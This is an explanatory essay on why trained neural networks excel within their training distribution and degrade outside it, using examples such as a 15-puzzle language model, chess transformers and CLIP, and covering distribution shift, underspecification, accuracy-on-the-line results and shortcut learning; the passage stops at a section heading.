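# Why trained AI systems excel in the domains they were trained for and degrade outside them

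## What training does, and what it means to leave the training distribution

Most AI systems now in use are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting them to bring the output closer to a target. Systems trained this way are often excellent at tasks like those in their training and much weaker at others, including some that a person would consider easier. How far the good performance extends depends heavily on which examples the training included.

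A small experiment from September 2026 shows the pattern clearly. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. A language model is a network that takes a sequence of symbols and outputs, for every symbol in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In a chatbot, the symbols are pieces of words. Bhatia's model had a vocabulary of seventeen symbols: the fifteen tiles, the gap, and a full stop meaning "solved". Each sentence starts with sixteen symbols that describe the starting board, followed by one symbol per move (the tile that slides into the gap) and the full stop. Bhatia drew a million starting boards at random, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, the "teacher", and trained the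 model on the resulting million sentences.

On 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards, the model played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It solved two of the others by another route and got two wrong. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. On a board already in order, where the correct output is just a full stop, it also started playing and lost. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

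Researchers call a profile like this jagged. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the expression "jagged intelligence" to a message by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a name for the fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and still fail at "very dumb" ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick replied that a 2023 paper he had co-written had already used the phrase "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy conceded that his phrase might have come from there. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reported in April that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. The mechanism behind such failures is easier to see in Bhatia's puzzle than in a chatbot, because we know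 exactly what the puzzle's training data looked like.

### One step of training

The adjustable numbers are usually called parameters. Before training, Bhatia's model plays at random, and most of its moves are physically impossible. The training program then goes through the teacher's sentences. At each point, it gives the model the sentence so far, and the model outputs probabilities for the next symbol. The program then checks the probability p that the model gave to the correct symbol. In language-model training, the error is usually −ln p, which is 0.03 when p = 0.97 and 4.6 when p = 0.01.

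An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose a little, and an optimiser shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Melanie Mitchell describes the same loop for chatbots in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. This is gradient descent, and one step of it reads

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

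where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the average error over a batch of examples, ∇L for the slope of that error, and η for the size of the step. The quantity that training lowers, here the average error, is the objective. The information that tells the process how to change the system, here the identity of the next symbol, is the training signal.

Training adjusts the parameters according to how well the model predicts the teacher's next symbol. Nothing in the loop refers to solving a puzzle, and the model ends up solving puzzles because the teacher did. This makes the 97 percent figure less strange. It estimates how one of the teacher's sentences would continue after these sixteen symbols, not whether the move helps, and nearly all the sentences behind the estimate continued for dozens of moves.

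### What the puzzle model had and had not met

Memorisation cannot explain the 2,996 successes. The puzzle has 10,461,394,944,000 (16!/2) solvable arrangements, according to Herbert Kociemba's *15-Puzzle Optimal Solver* (2024), and a million is about one ten-millionth of that. Bhatia also tested the model on boards outside the training set. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and this model generalises almost perfectly to random boards.

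However, Bhatia drew the test boards in the same way as the training boards. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs or tasks appear during training. In this experiment, a random draw gives every solvable board the same chance, so the board one move from solved is exactly as likely as any particular scrambled board among the 3,000. Boards that close to solved are improbable as a group, but the improbability of that single board can't explain why the model failed on it.

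Korf and Schultze (2005) used exhaustive search to count the boards at each distance from the solved one. Two boards are one move away, and 3,418,020 are within twenty moves, about one in three million of the total. The average board needs 52.59 moves even with perfect play, according to Kociemba. A million random draws therefore contain, on average, a third of a board within twenty moves of the goal, and the odds are better than two to one that they contain none. A scrambled test board resembles the training boards in the features that matter for how to begin, since most of its tiles are out of place and its solution is long, while a board one move from solved has neither feature. In Bhatia's plot of accuracy against difficulty, accuracy is near perfect where training boards are plentiful and falls steeply as they become easier and rarer.

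Training practically never included a sequence that starts with a nearly solved board, with ordered tiles in the first sixteen places and the stop a symbol or two later. Every solution passes through nearly solved boards, so the training set does contain a million examples of playing the last move and stopping. But in those examples the nearly solved board is not written out. The model has to work it out from the sixteen opening symbols and a long run of moves, and the final move comes late in the sequence. The lack of easy starts is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the failure well. A rule like "after the board, open a long solution" would almost never have led to a wrong prediction in training. That would make it a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If the inference is right, adding sequences with easy starts should repair much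 of the damage.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or tasks in training and those in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test. We can sort shifts using two distributions, where X is the input and Y is the right answer. P(X) is how often each input turns up, and P(Y | X) is how the right answer depends on the input.

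In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. The one-move board is another example, since the rules of the puzzle are the same for every board.

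In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to tell which points in a network of twenty have a path between them. The training examples were random networks in which each possible link was present with probability 0.08, and on new networks of that sort the models almost always got every pair right. Ye and colleagues then tested the models on two simple layouts: two separate chains of ten points, and two separate clusters of ten in which every point links to every other. The share of networks that the models got entirely right fell to nearly zero. Adding layers did not help, and neither did an extensive search over training settings. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because Ye and colleagues proved that two layers of a simplified transformer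 can handle paths of up to nine links, the longest path in a chain of ten points.

In a concept shift, the rule itself changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to express a negative judgement but that speakers have since adopted as slang for something good. A model that learned the old rule well can therefore go wrong even on inputs that were common in its training. It needs new information, for instance from further training on recent examples.

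*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studies CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, and distinguishes two more cases, new combinations of familiar parts and wholly new domains. Suppose the training images include photographs of dogs and sketches of chairs but no sketches of dogs. A sketch of a dog is then a new combination. If the training images include no sketches at all, the same sketch belongs to a new domain. Both cases are kinds of changed input, because the rule stays the same (a drawn dog still counts as a dog).

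*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the idea of covariate shift is useful only if the rule linking inputs to outputs really is stable. One of its examples is a medical model that moves from one hospital to another, where the scanners, the patients, and the local convention about what to record as disease may differ.

Chess allows a direct comparison because researchers can change the inputs and the goal separately and check every move. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of about 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, on more than 500 million positions from online games. They then had it play three versions of the game, in tournaments against weakened engines and on the public server Lichess.

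| Version | What differs from training | Legal moves in tournaments | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | almost nothing | 99.92% | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order; same rules, same goal | 99.36% | 42.9% |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king; Black wins by capturing everything | 95.96% | 8.4% |

The model followed the rules nearly everywhere. Its strength of play held up under the shuffled starting positions of Chess960 but collapsed in Horde, where both the pieces and one side's goal are new. The apparent drop in strength depends on the opponent, however. In the tournaments against engines, the model came third of six at standard chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde, so it did fare worse from shuffled starts. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players also rely on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish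 searches for the best move in the same way from any position. If so, the model appeared robust on Lichess partly because its opponents were in unfamiliar positions too.

### Rare and absent

*Contextures* (2025), a work on how networks learn representations, further divides the cases where only the inputs change. In a subpopulation shift, all the new inputs have some probability under the training distribution, but ones that were rare in training become common in use. In domain generalisation, some of the new inputs have no probability under the training distribution. The term "out of distribution" covers both. Training on rare cases affects the network's parameters, though perhaps only slightly. If a case was absent from training, the network's performance on it depends entirely on how the network happens to extend what it learned from other cases.

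What the training data covers also depends on how many examples are drawn. Boards within twenty moves of the goal are so rare under Bhatia's distribution that a sample of a million probably contains none. A sample of a billion would contain about three hundred, but would almost certainly miss both of the one-move boards. Drawing more data in the same way extends the coverage slowly, and the easiest boards, which a six-year-old could solve, are covered last.

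A model can perform well on kinds of input that were absent from its training data. Mészáros and colleagues removed from a chess training set every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as a board with three white queens. These positions made up 0.43 percent of the original data. The trained model's moves in such positions were still legal more than 97 percent of the time. On puzzles of this type, it found the chess engine Stockfish's top move in 67.7 percent of cases, compared with 70.5 percent on ordinary puzzles. A third queen moves like the other two, and the model evidently applied what it had learned about queens. The researchers also tested boards with up to fifteen white knights, which are far from anything in a real game. On these boards, 90.2 percent of the model's moves were legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's top move. Knowing that an input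 is out of distribution is therefore a reason to expect worse performance, but it isn't enough to predict how much worse, or in which part of the task.

### The stages behind a current language model

The systems that most people now call "AI" go through the same kind of loop, but in stages and at a much larger scale. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else the developer can collect. All later training is called post-training. Some of it is imitation, in which the model still learns by prediction, but from chosen examples of good conversation, correctly followed instructions and well-structured code. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from people who pick the better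 of several responses, as Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review explains, or from a program that checks the result. Automatic checking works well for mathematics and code because, as Metz notes, the answers are either right or wrong. Each stage has its own training distribution, so a subject can be covered thoroughly in the pretraining text but never appear as a task with a reward.

### Narrow, relative to the internet

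Bhatia's model is clearly narrow, since its world has only seventeen symbols. For models pretrained on much of the internet, by contrast, *Contextures* claims that it is enough to study subpopulation shift, because test cases missing from so large a pretraining set are very unlikely. On that view, almost nothing is truly outside the training distribution, though some cases are covered more thinly than others.

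The best evidence that training coverage explains much of a model's apparent ability to generalise comes from images. CLIP was accurate on sketches, paintings and clip art, which earlier models trained on photographs handled badly, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalise to unfamiliar domains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) examined a web collection of about 200 million images, of the kind used to train such models, and found that at least 7.9 percent were drawings and other renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that a strict filter had passed as natural photographs, and it correctly named the object in 17.8 percent of renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total the same, this rose to 40.8 percent, while accuracy on photographs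 fell only from 39.7 to 39.0 percent.

Most of the apparent generalization to a new domain therefore came from training on examples from that domain. Some of the generalization was real, since 17.8 percent is well above zero, and how much carries over depends partly on the mix of training data. The 2025 study of CLIP, which controlled the training mixture in a similar way, found that models performed better out of distribution after training on a diverse set of domains than after training on natural images alone.

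For a language model, then, "narrow" has to mean narrow relative to what people have written and what developers have chosen to add. That range is very wide, but the data covers parts of it thinly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that language models cope with mild changes of input because their training data is extensive, but that performance can drop abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Some material cannot be in the data because it does not exist yet. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists new laws and software tools among the things a deployed language model will encounter. Metz also points out that the internet records comparatively little of what happens in the physical world.

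With commercial systems, it is often hard to tell whether a question falls outside the training distribution. In the second half of 2025, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Metz reports that they recommended walking. Cars, repair shops and advice to walk short distances are all common in text, but questions that combine them so that the car itself has to make the trip are presumably uncommon. That would make this question a new combination of familiar parts, like the sketch of the dog. Chatbot users usually have no way to check this against the training data, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues could count the drawings in their training set.

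## Why low error in training guarantees little elsewhere

Gradient descent lowers an average, and an average can be low while some cases go badly wrong. Write P for the training distribution, f for the network, and ℓ for the loss, which is the error on a single example. The objective is then

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

where x is an input, y is the right answer, and E_P is the average over examples from P. Statisticians call this quantity the risk. Now sort the examples into kinds, where kind k turns up with probability P(k) and the network's average loss on it is R_k(f). The same objective becomes

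R_P(f) = Σ P(k) · R_k(f)

so each kind of case counts in proportion to its frequency. How easy or important a case is makes no difference, unless the developer builds that into the loss or the data.

In the 15 puzzle, about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of solved. Failing on all of these boards adds only 0.00003 percentage points to a model's overall failure rate. Bhatia's model failed on two of 3,000 test boards, a rate about two thousand times as large. The test was unlikely to reveal the weakness, because the chance that 3,000 random boards include even one board that close to solved is about one in a thousand.

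Developers set many of these weights for a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of sources, P_pre = Σ α_j P_j, where α_j is the share of source j. Raising the share of code, for instance, makes errors on code count more and errors on everything else count less.

### The error after a shift

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in use. The error in use is the training loss with new weights:

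R_Q(f) = E_P[ (Q(x) / P(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more common an input is in use than in training. The formula holds if each input has the same right answer in training and in use, and if every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give these conditions for the problem of correcting a biased sample.

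If half the boards in a puzzle book are within twenty moves of solved, those easy boards are about 1.5 million times as common in the book as in training, and the rest are about half as common. A model that fails on all the easy boards then goes from an error rate of 0.07 percent in training to about 50 percent on the book, although neither the model nor the rules of the puzzle have changed.

If the ratio never exceeds some number B, then R_Q is at most B times R_P. This guarantee is weak, because the training error would have to be below one in 150 million to guarantee an error below 1 percent in the puzzle book. Estimating the new error from the old data doesn't work well either. In a sample of a million random boards, each failed easy board adds 150 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate for the easy half of the book is therefore zero if the sample has no failed easy boards and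 at least 150 percent otherwise, when the true figure is 50 percent.

The formula cannot be used where P is zero, because the ratio is undefined there. Two networks that give the same outputs wherever P is positive have the same training risk, whatever they do elsewhere. When Mészáros and colleagues removed all positions with promoted pawns from their chess data, the training objective did not depend on how well a network could play those positions.

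### A bound on the new error

A well-known theorem limits how bad things can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves another. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learning method can choose from, and let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h before and after the shift. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

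ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term, ε_P(h), is the error that training tries to lower.

The distance ½ d(P, Q) is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. It therefore depends on H as well as on the two distributions. Estimating it requires only inputs, without the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues showed that one can estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell inputs from P apart from inputs from Q. If no classifier in H can do so, that distance is small.

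The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large if no classifier in H can do well on both, for instance because the same input has different right answers before and after the shift.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error under P and Q. The classifier h can be wrong under Q only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher under Q than under P, and they can disagree under P only where one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

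In some cases the bound gives no protection. Suppose the task is to decide whether a board is already solved. A classifier that always answers no is right on all but one of the ten trillion boards, so its training error is practically zero. A correct classifier exists, so λ is zero too. But the two classifiers agree on almost every random board and disagree on the solved one. If Q consists of the solved board alone, the distance is practically 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent, which is the rate the classifier that always answers no has on Q.

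The bound is most useful when the distributions are close and H is limited. Large neural networks can represent a great many functions, which tends to make the distance large. Measuring λ also requires correct labels from the new domain, which are usually missing. Ben-David and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee is relative to the best joint classifier, not absolute. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the actual error may be far lower.

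### No free lunch

A better learning method cannot remove the problem entirely. No-free-lunch theorems show that no method does well on all problems unless we make strong assumptions about them. Suppose three inputs are missing from the training data and the answer to each is yes or no, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Averaged over all eight, any method gets half the answers right, so a method that continues the pattern in the data does no better than one that reverses it.

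The result depends on giving all eight possibilities equal weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that equal weighting poorly describes the problems people care about, which share a lot of structure. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. There are far fewer short programs than long lists of yes-or-no answers, so fewer than one in a million of those lists can be shortened by more than twenty bits. Almost all the problems in the no-free-lunch average are therefore close to pure noise, and people don't train networks on such problems. I take the theorems to show that learning requires some assumption, not that it is hopeless.

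### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when a problem has plenty of structure, several solutions can fit the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same error on the training distribution.

A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both start out growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. But the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and under 5 percent in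 the second. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs, they scored 75.9 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

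The spread between copies is small compared with the 56 points they lost on average. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but the loss they share must come from what they had in common, such as the data and the architecture. The effect of the seed also depends on the test. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports much larger differences in a more recent experiment. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code names, so the transformers could learn where they were only from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each transformer (trained it further) on a new task, finding the angle between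 two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

The networks again differed only in their seeds, and their final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another. Median accuracy was 0.89 on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of the 278 networks scored below about 0.2, Yang and Park's threshold for counting a network as generalising.

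Yang and Park traced the difference to the networks' internal maps. When they trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activity of one of the best, the poor networks' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to reproduce the good network's outputs left it at 0.07. The poor networks already agreed with the good one on the most likely next symbol about 81 percent of the time. Networks can therefore behave similarly on the training distribution while working quite differently inside, and the difference can matter later. These networks are very small and their world is artificial, but copying internal activity also produced gains in two language models with 160 and 410 million parameters.

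### Why networks generalise at all

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, which one training finds depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others. A good deal of evidence suggests that neural networks are biased toward simple functions.

Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, which allows 2^128 possible rules for answering them. If every rule were equally likely to be picked, the same one would practically never come up twice. A rule can also be picked by giving a network random parameters and recording its answer to every combination of inputs. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments that did this and found simple rules disproportionately often. Evidently, many more parameter settings produce a given simple rule than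 a given complicated one. A search that starts at random and stops once it fits the data is therefore more likely to end on a simple rule. Since real data also tend to have simple descriptions, this tendency usually helps.

However, the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developer wanted. Suppose a model is trained to recognize solved tile puzzles using a million random boards, none of which is solved. The rule "no board is solved" is very simple and fits the data perfectly. A rule that compares each tile with its proper place is more complicated and fits no better.

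*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a geometric example of how inductive bias determines what a network does outside its training data. The task was to compute 1/r² from a point's position, where r is the point's distance from the centre. One set of networks had rotational symmetry built in, so they computed r exactly and had to learn only how the value depends on it. At angles missing from the training data, their error hardly changed, going from 0.049 to 0.046, because the symmetry was the right assumption about angles. At distances missing from the training data, where the symmetry didn't help, their error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of networks without it.

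The ordinary networks were also wrong at the new distances, but they agreed closely with one another. Their units produce outputs made up of straight segments, so outside the data the networks continue in straight lines, whereas 1/r² is a curve. Developers sometimes train several networks and treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability. These networks agreed because they shared an inductive bias, so their agreement was not evidence that the answer was right.

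### Accuracy on the line

Performance after a shift is often surprisingly regular, although nothing so far rules out erratic performance. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy before. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, once both axes were stretched near 0 and 100 percent. R² measures the line's fit as the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that the line accounts for.

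| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| Small photographs, to a new collection built in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs, to a new collection built in the same way | 0.996 |
| Small photographs, to the same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, to new cameras, for models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
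| The same, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Small photographs, to the same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the number of training examples generally moved a model along the line, not off it. On the small photographs, even much older methods, such as copying the answer of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as neural networks. Miller and colleagues point out that a bound like Ben-David's cannot account for this. It limits the gap between the two accuracies, so it makes the new accuracy predictable only when the two are nearly equal.

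Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Picture two classes as round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that stretches the axes (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve). With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier at 95 percent falls to about 87.5, and one at 99 percent to about 95. The random displacement has little effect because, with so many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on. The argument fails if the shift is aimed at the classifier's weaknesses.

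The line is compatible with underspecification. It relates models whose ordinary accuracy differs widely, whereas D'Amour's fifty copies all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy. They differed in how far they fell from the line, and that scatter can be tiny for one shift and large for another.

For some shifts there is no clear line. In one of Miller's tests, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that were 95 percent accurate on the hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at a new hospital. Random noise also broke the pattern, as the table shows, but noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs brought R² back to 0.93.

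### When the line holds

Work since 2025 has supported the line but narrowed its meaning. In image recognition, *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models lose less accuracy under gradual changes such as worsening weather, and attributed this to their higher accuracy under ordinary conditions rather than to size itself.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average over all test cases can hide a subset on which the models that do better in familiar settings tend to do worse. Across 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays as normal or not, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on a new one had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, 77 percent of the new hospital's total, the correlation was −0.60.

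An algorithm chose the subset to make the correlation negative, so some scepticism is reasonable. But Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models not used in the selection, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The size of such subsets varied a lot. In a test that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal was about 6 percent of the images. I think this is good evidence that reversals can be large, but weaker evidence about how often they matter in practice.

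*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of tests explains much of the linear trend between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the popular tests it examines still show the trend, which suggests that those tests seldom change the shortcuts in ways that harm accuracy.

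Errors in the training labels can also break the correlation between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy outside it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens when the input also has many irrelevant features, and that larger datasets do not fix the problem and may make it worse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources, where how often each answer is correct at each source changes between training and use. The lowest accuracy on any group before the change did not reliably predict the lowest accuracy after it, although this comparison rests on only five training runs.

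For language models, the closest equivalent relates losses instead of accuracies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during training. A model's loss on general text predicted its loss on test questions through a smooth curve,

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where each E is the lowest loss achievable on that data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size of the model had almost no effect on the curve, and replacing the transformer with a very different architecture had little. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ on the test questions if they learned from different text.

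*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ordinary loss predicts out-of-distribution loss better than several geometric measures of a model's internals do. This may be compatible with Yang and Park's finding that networks with similar losses had very different abilities after fine-tuning. Their networks' losses all lay within a 5 percent band, which left little variation to explain the differences in ability, and they tested the networks on a new task after further training. Loss may predict performance well across models of very different quality but poorly among models that are nearly equal.

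Rewording a question is a milder change. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open language models questions from six datasets, with each question presented in 24 ways. The versions differed in phrasing, worked examples and other details that should not affect the answer. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in consistency. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate and were consistent on 81 to 94 percent of the questions. If the errors had fallen at random, they would have been consistent on 33 to 54 percent. Still, models with nearly equal accuracy sometimes differed in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's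 gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller on 56 percent.

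## Cues and goals that are right only in training

Yang and Park's transformers had similar losses in pretraining because several solutions fitted the same examples. In many practical cases, researchers can identify the competing solutions. The training data contains two cues that both point to the right answer, and the network comes to rely on one that later stops being reliable. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called this shortcut learning and argued, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

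### How the easier cue wins

Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a worrying growth before photographing it. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noticed that their skin-cancer network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their data, photographs with rulers showed malignant lesions more often than photographs without them. The ruler was therefore a real clue to malignancy, but the clue came from the doctor's suspicion rather than from the skin. Patients usually don't include a ruler when they photograph lesions with their own phones, and its absence would make the network more likely to call nearly any of those lesions harmless, including cancers.

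A very small model shows how training produces such a preference. Let the right answer y be +1 or −1, and let there be two cues, x₁ and x₂, each also +1 or −1. The model adds the cues up with adjustable weights, s = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and gives the right answer the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ys)). If both weights start at zero, the model gives each answer 50 percent. The first step of gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to

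½ · (2r − 1)

where r is the share of training examples in which that cue is right. A cue that is right 85 percent of the time gets a push of 0.35, one that is right 75 percent of the time gets 0.25, and one that is right half the time gets nothing.

A model also learns to rely faster on cues that are easier to pick up. Suppose the first cue takes the values +3 or −3 and the second +1 or −1. The first cue's weight then grows three times as fast, and each unit of weight moves the score three times as far, so its influence grows nine times as fast at first, even if both cues are equally reliable. In a photograph, the colour of the background covers thousands of pixels and takes almost no processing to detect, whereas the model has to piece together the shape of an object over many layers.

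The easy cue's early lead tends to last because each example changes the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to the right answer. Once the easy cue has raised p from 0.5 to 0.97, an example has about one-seventeenth of the effect it had at the start. From then on, the slower cue gains strength mostly from examples where the easy cue points to the wrong answer. If there are none, the slower cue may stay weak however long training continues.

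A real network is far more complicated, and its bias towards simple functions also plays a part, but the outcome is often similar. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises work on image recognition in which networks relied on an object's background or texture, so they classified the same object differently in different surroundings. Collecting more images doesn't help much if all the images a developer can collect share the same bias, such as similar backgrounds.

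### Coloured digits

It is hard to say exactly how reliable each cue in medical photographs is. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues, introduced a test in which the experimenters set the reliability of each cue. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The experimenters first flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads every digit perfectly can be right only 75 percent of the time. They then colour each digit red or green to match its label, but with a different error rate in each set of images. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same data, reports 30,000 images in each of the two training sets and 10,000 in the test set.

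| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Answer by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Over the two training sets together, colour is right 85 percent of the time and shape 75 percent. When the two disagree in training, colour is right about 65 percent of the time, so even the best possible combination of them always gives the answer that colour indicates, and shape affects only how confident the network should be. A network that combined them this way would therefore get 85 percent right in training and 10 percent in the test, where guessing would get 50.

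Using colour also gives a lower average training error than using shape, where the error is −ln p and p is the probability assigned to the correct answer. A network that answers by colour alone, always with 85 percent confidence, has a training error of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for one that answers by shape with 75 percent confidence. In the test, the colour network's error rises to 1.72, well above the 0.69 from giving both answers 50 percent.

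The training objective is lower for the network that relies on colour, so inductive bias isn't needed to explain this failure. More data from the same two sets, in the same proportions, wouldn't change this. Shape would be the better single cue on average only if more than 13 percent of the training images came from the reversed set.

### Looking for cues that stay reliable

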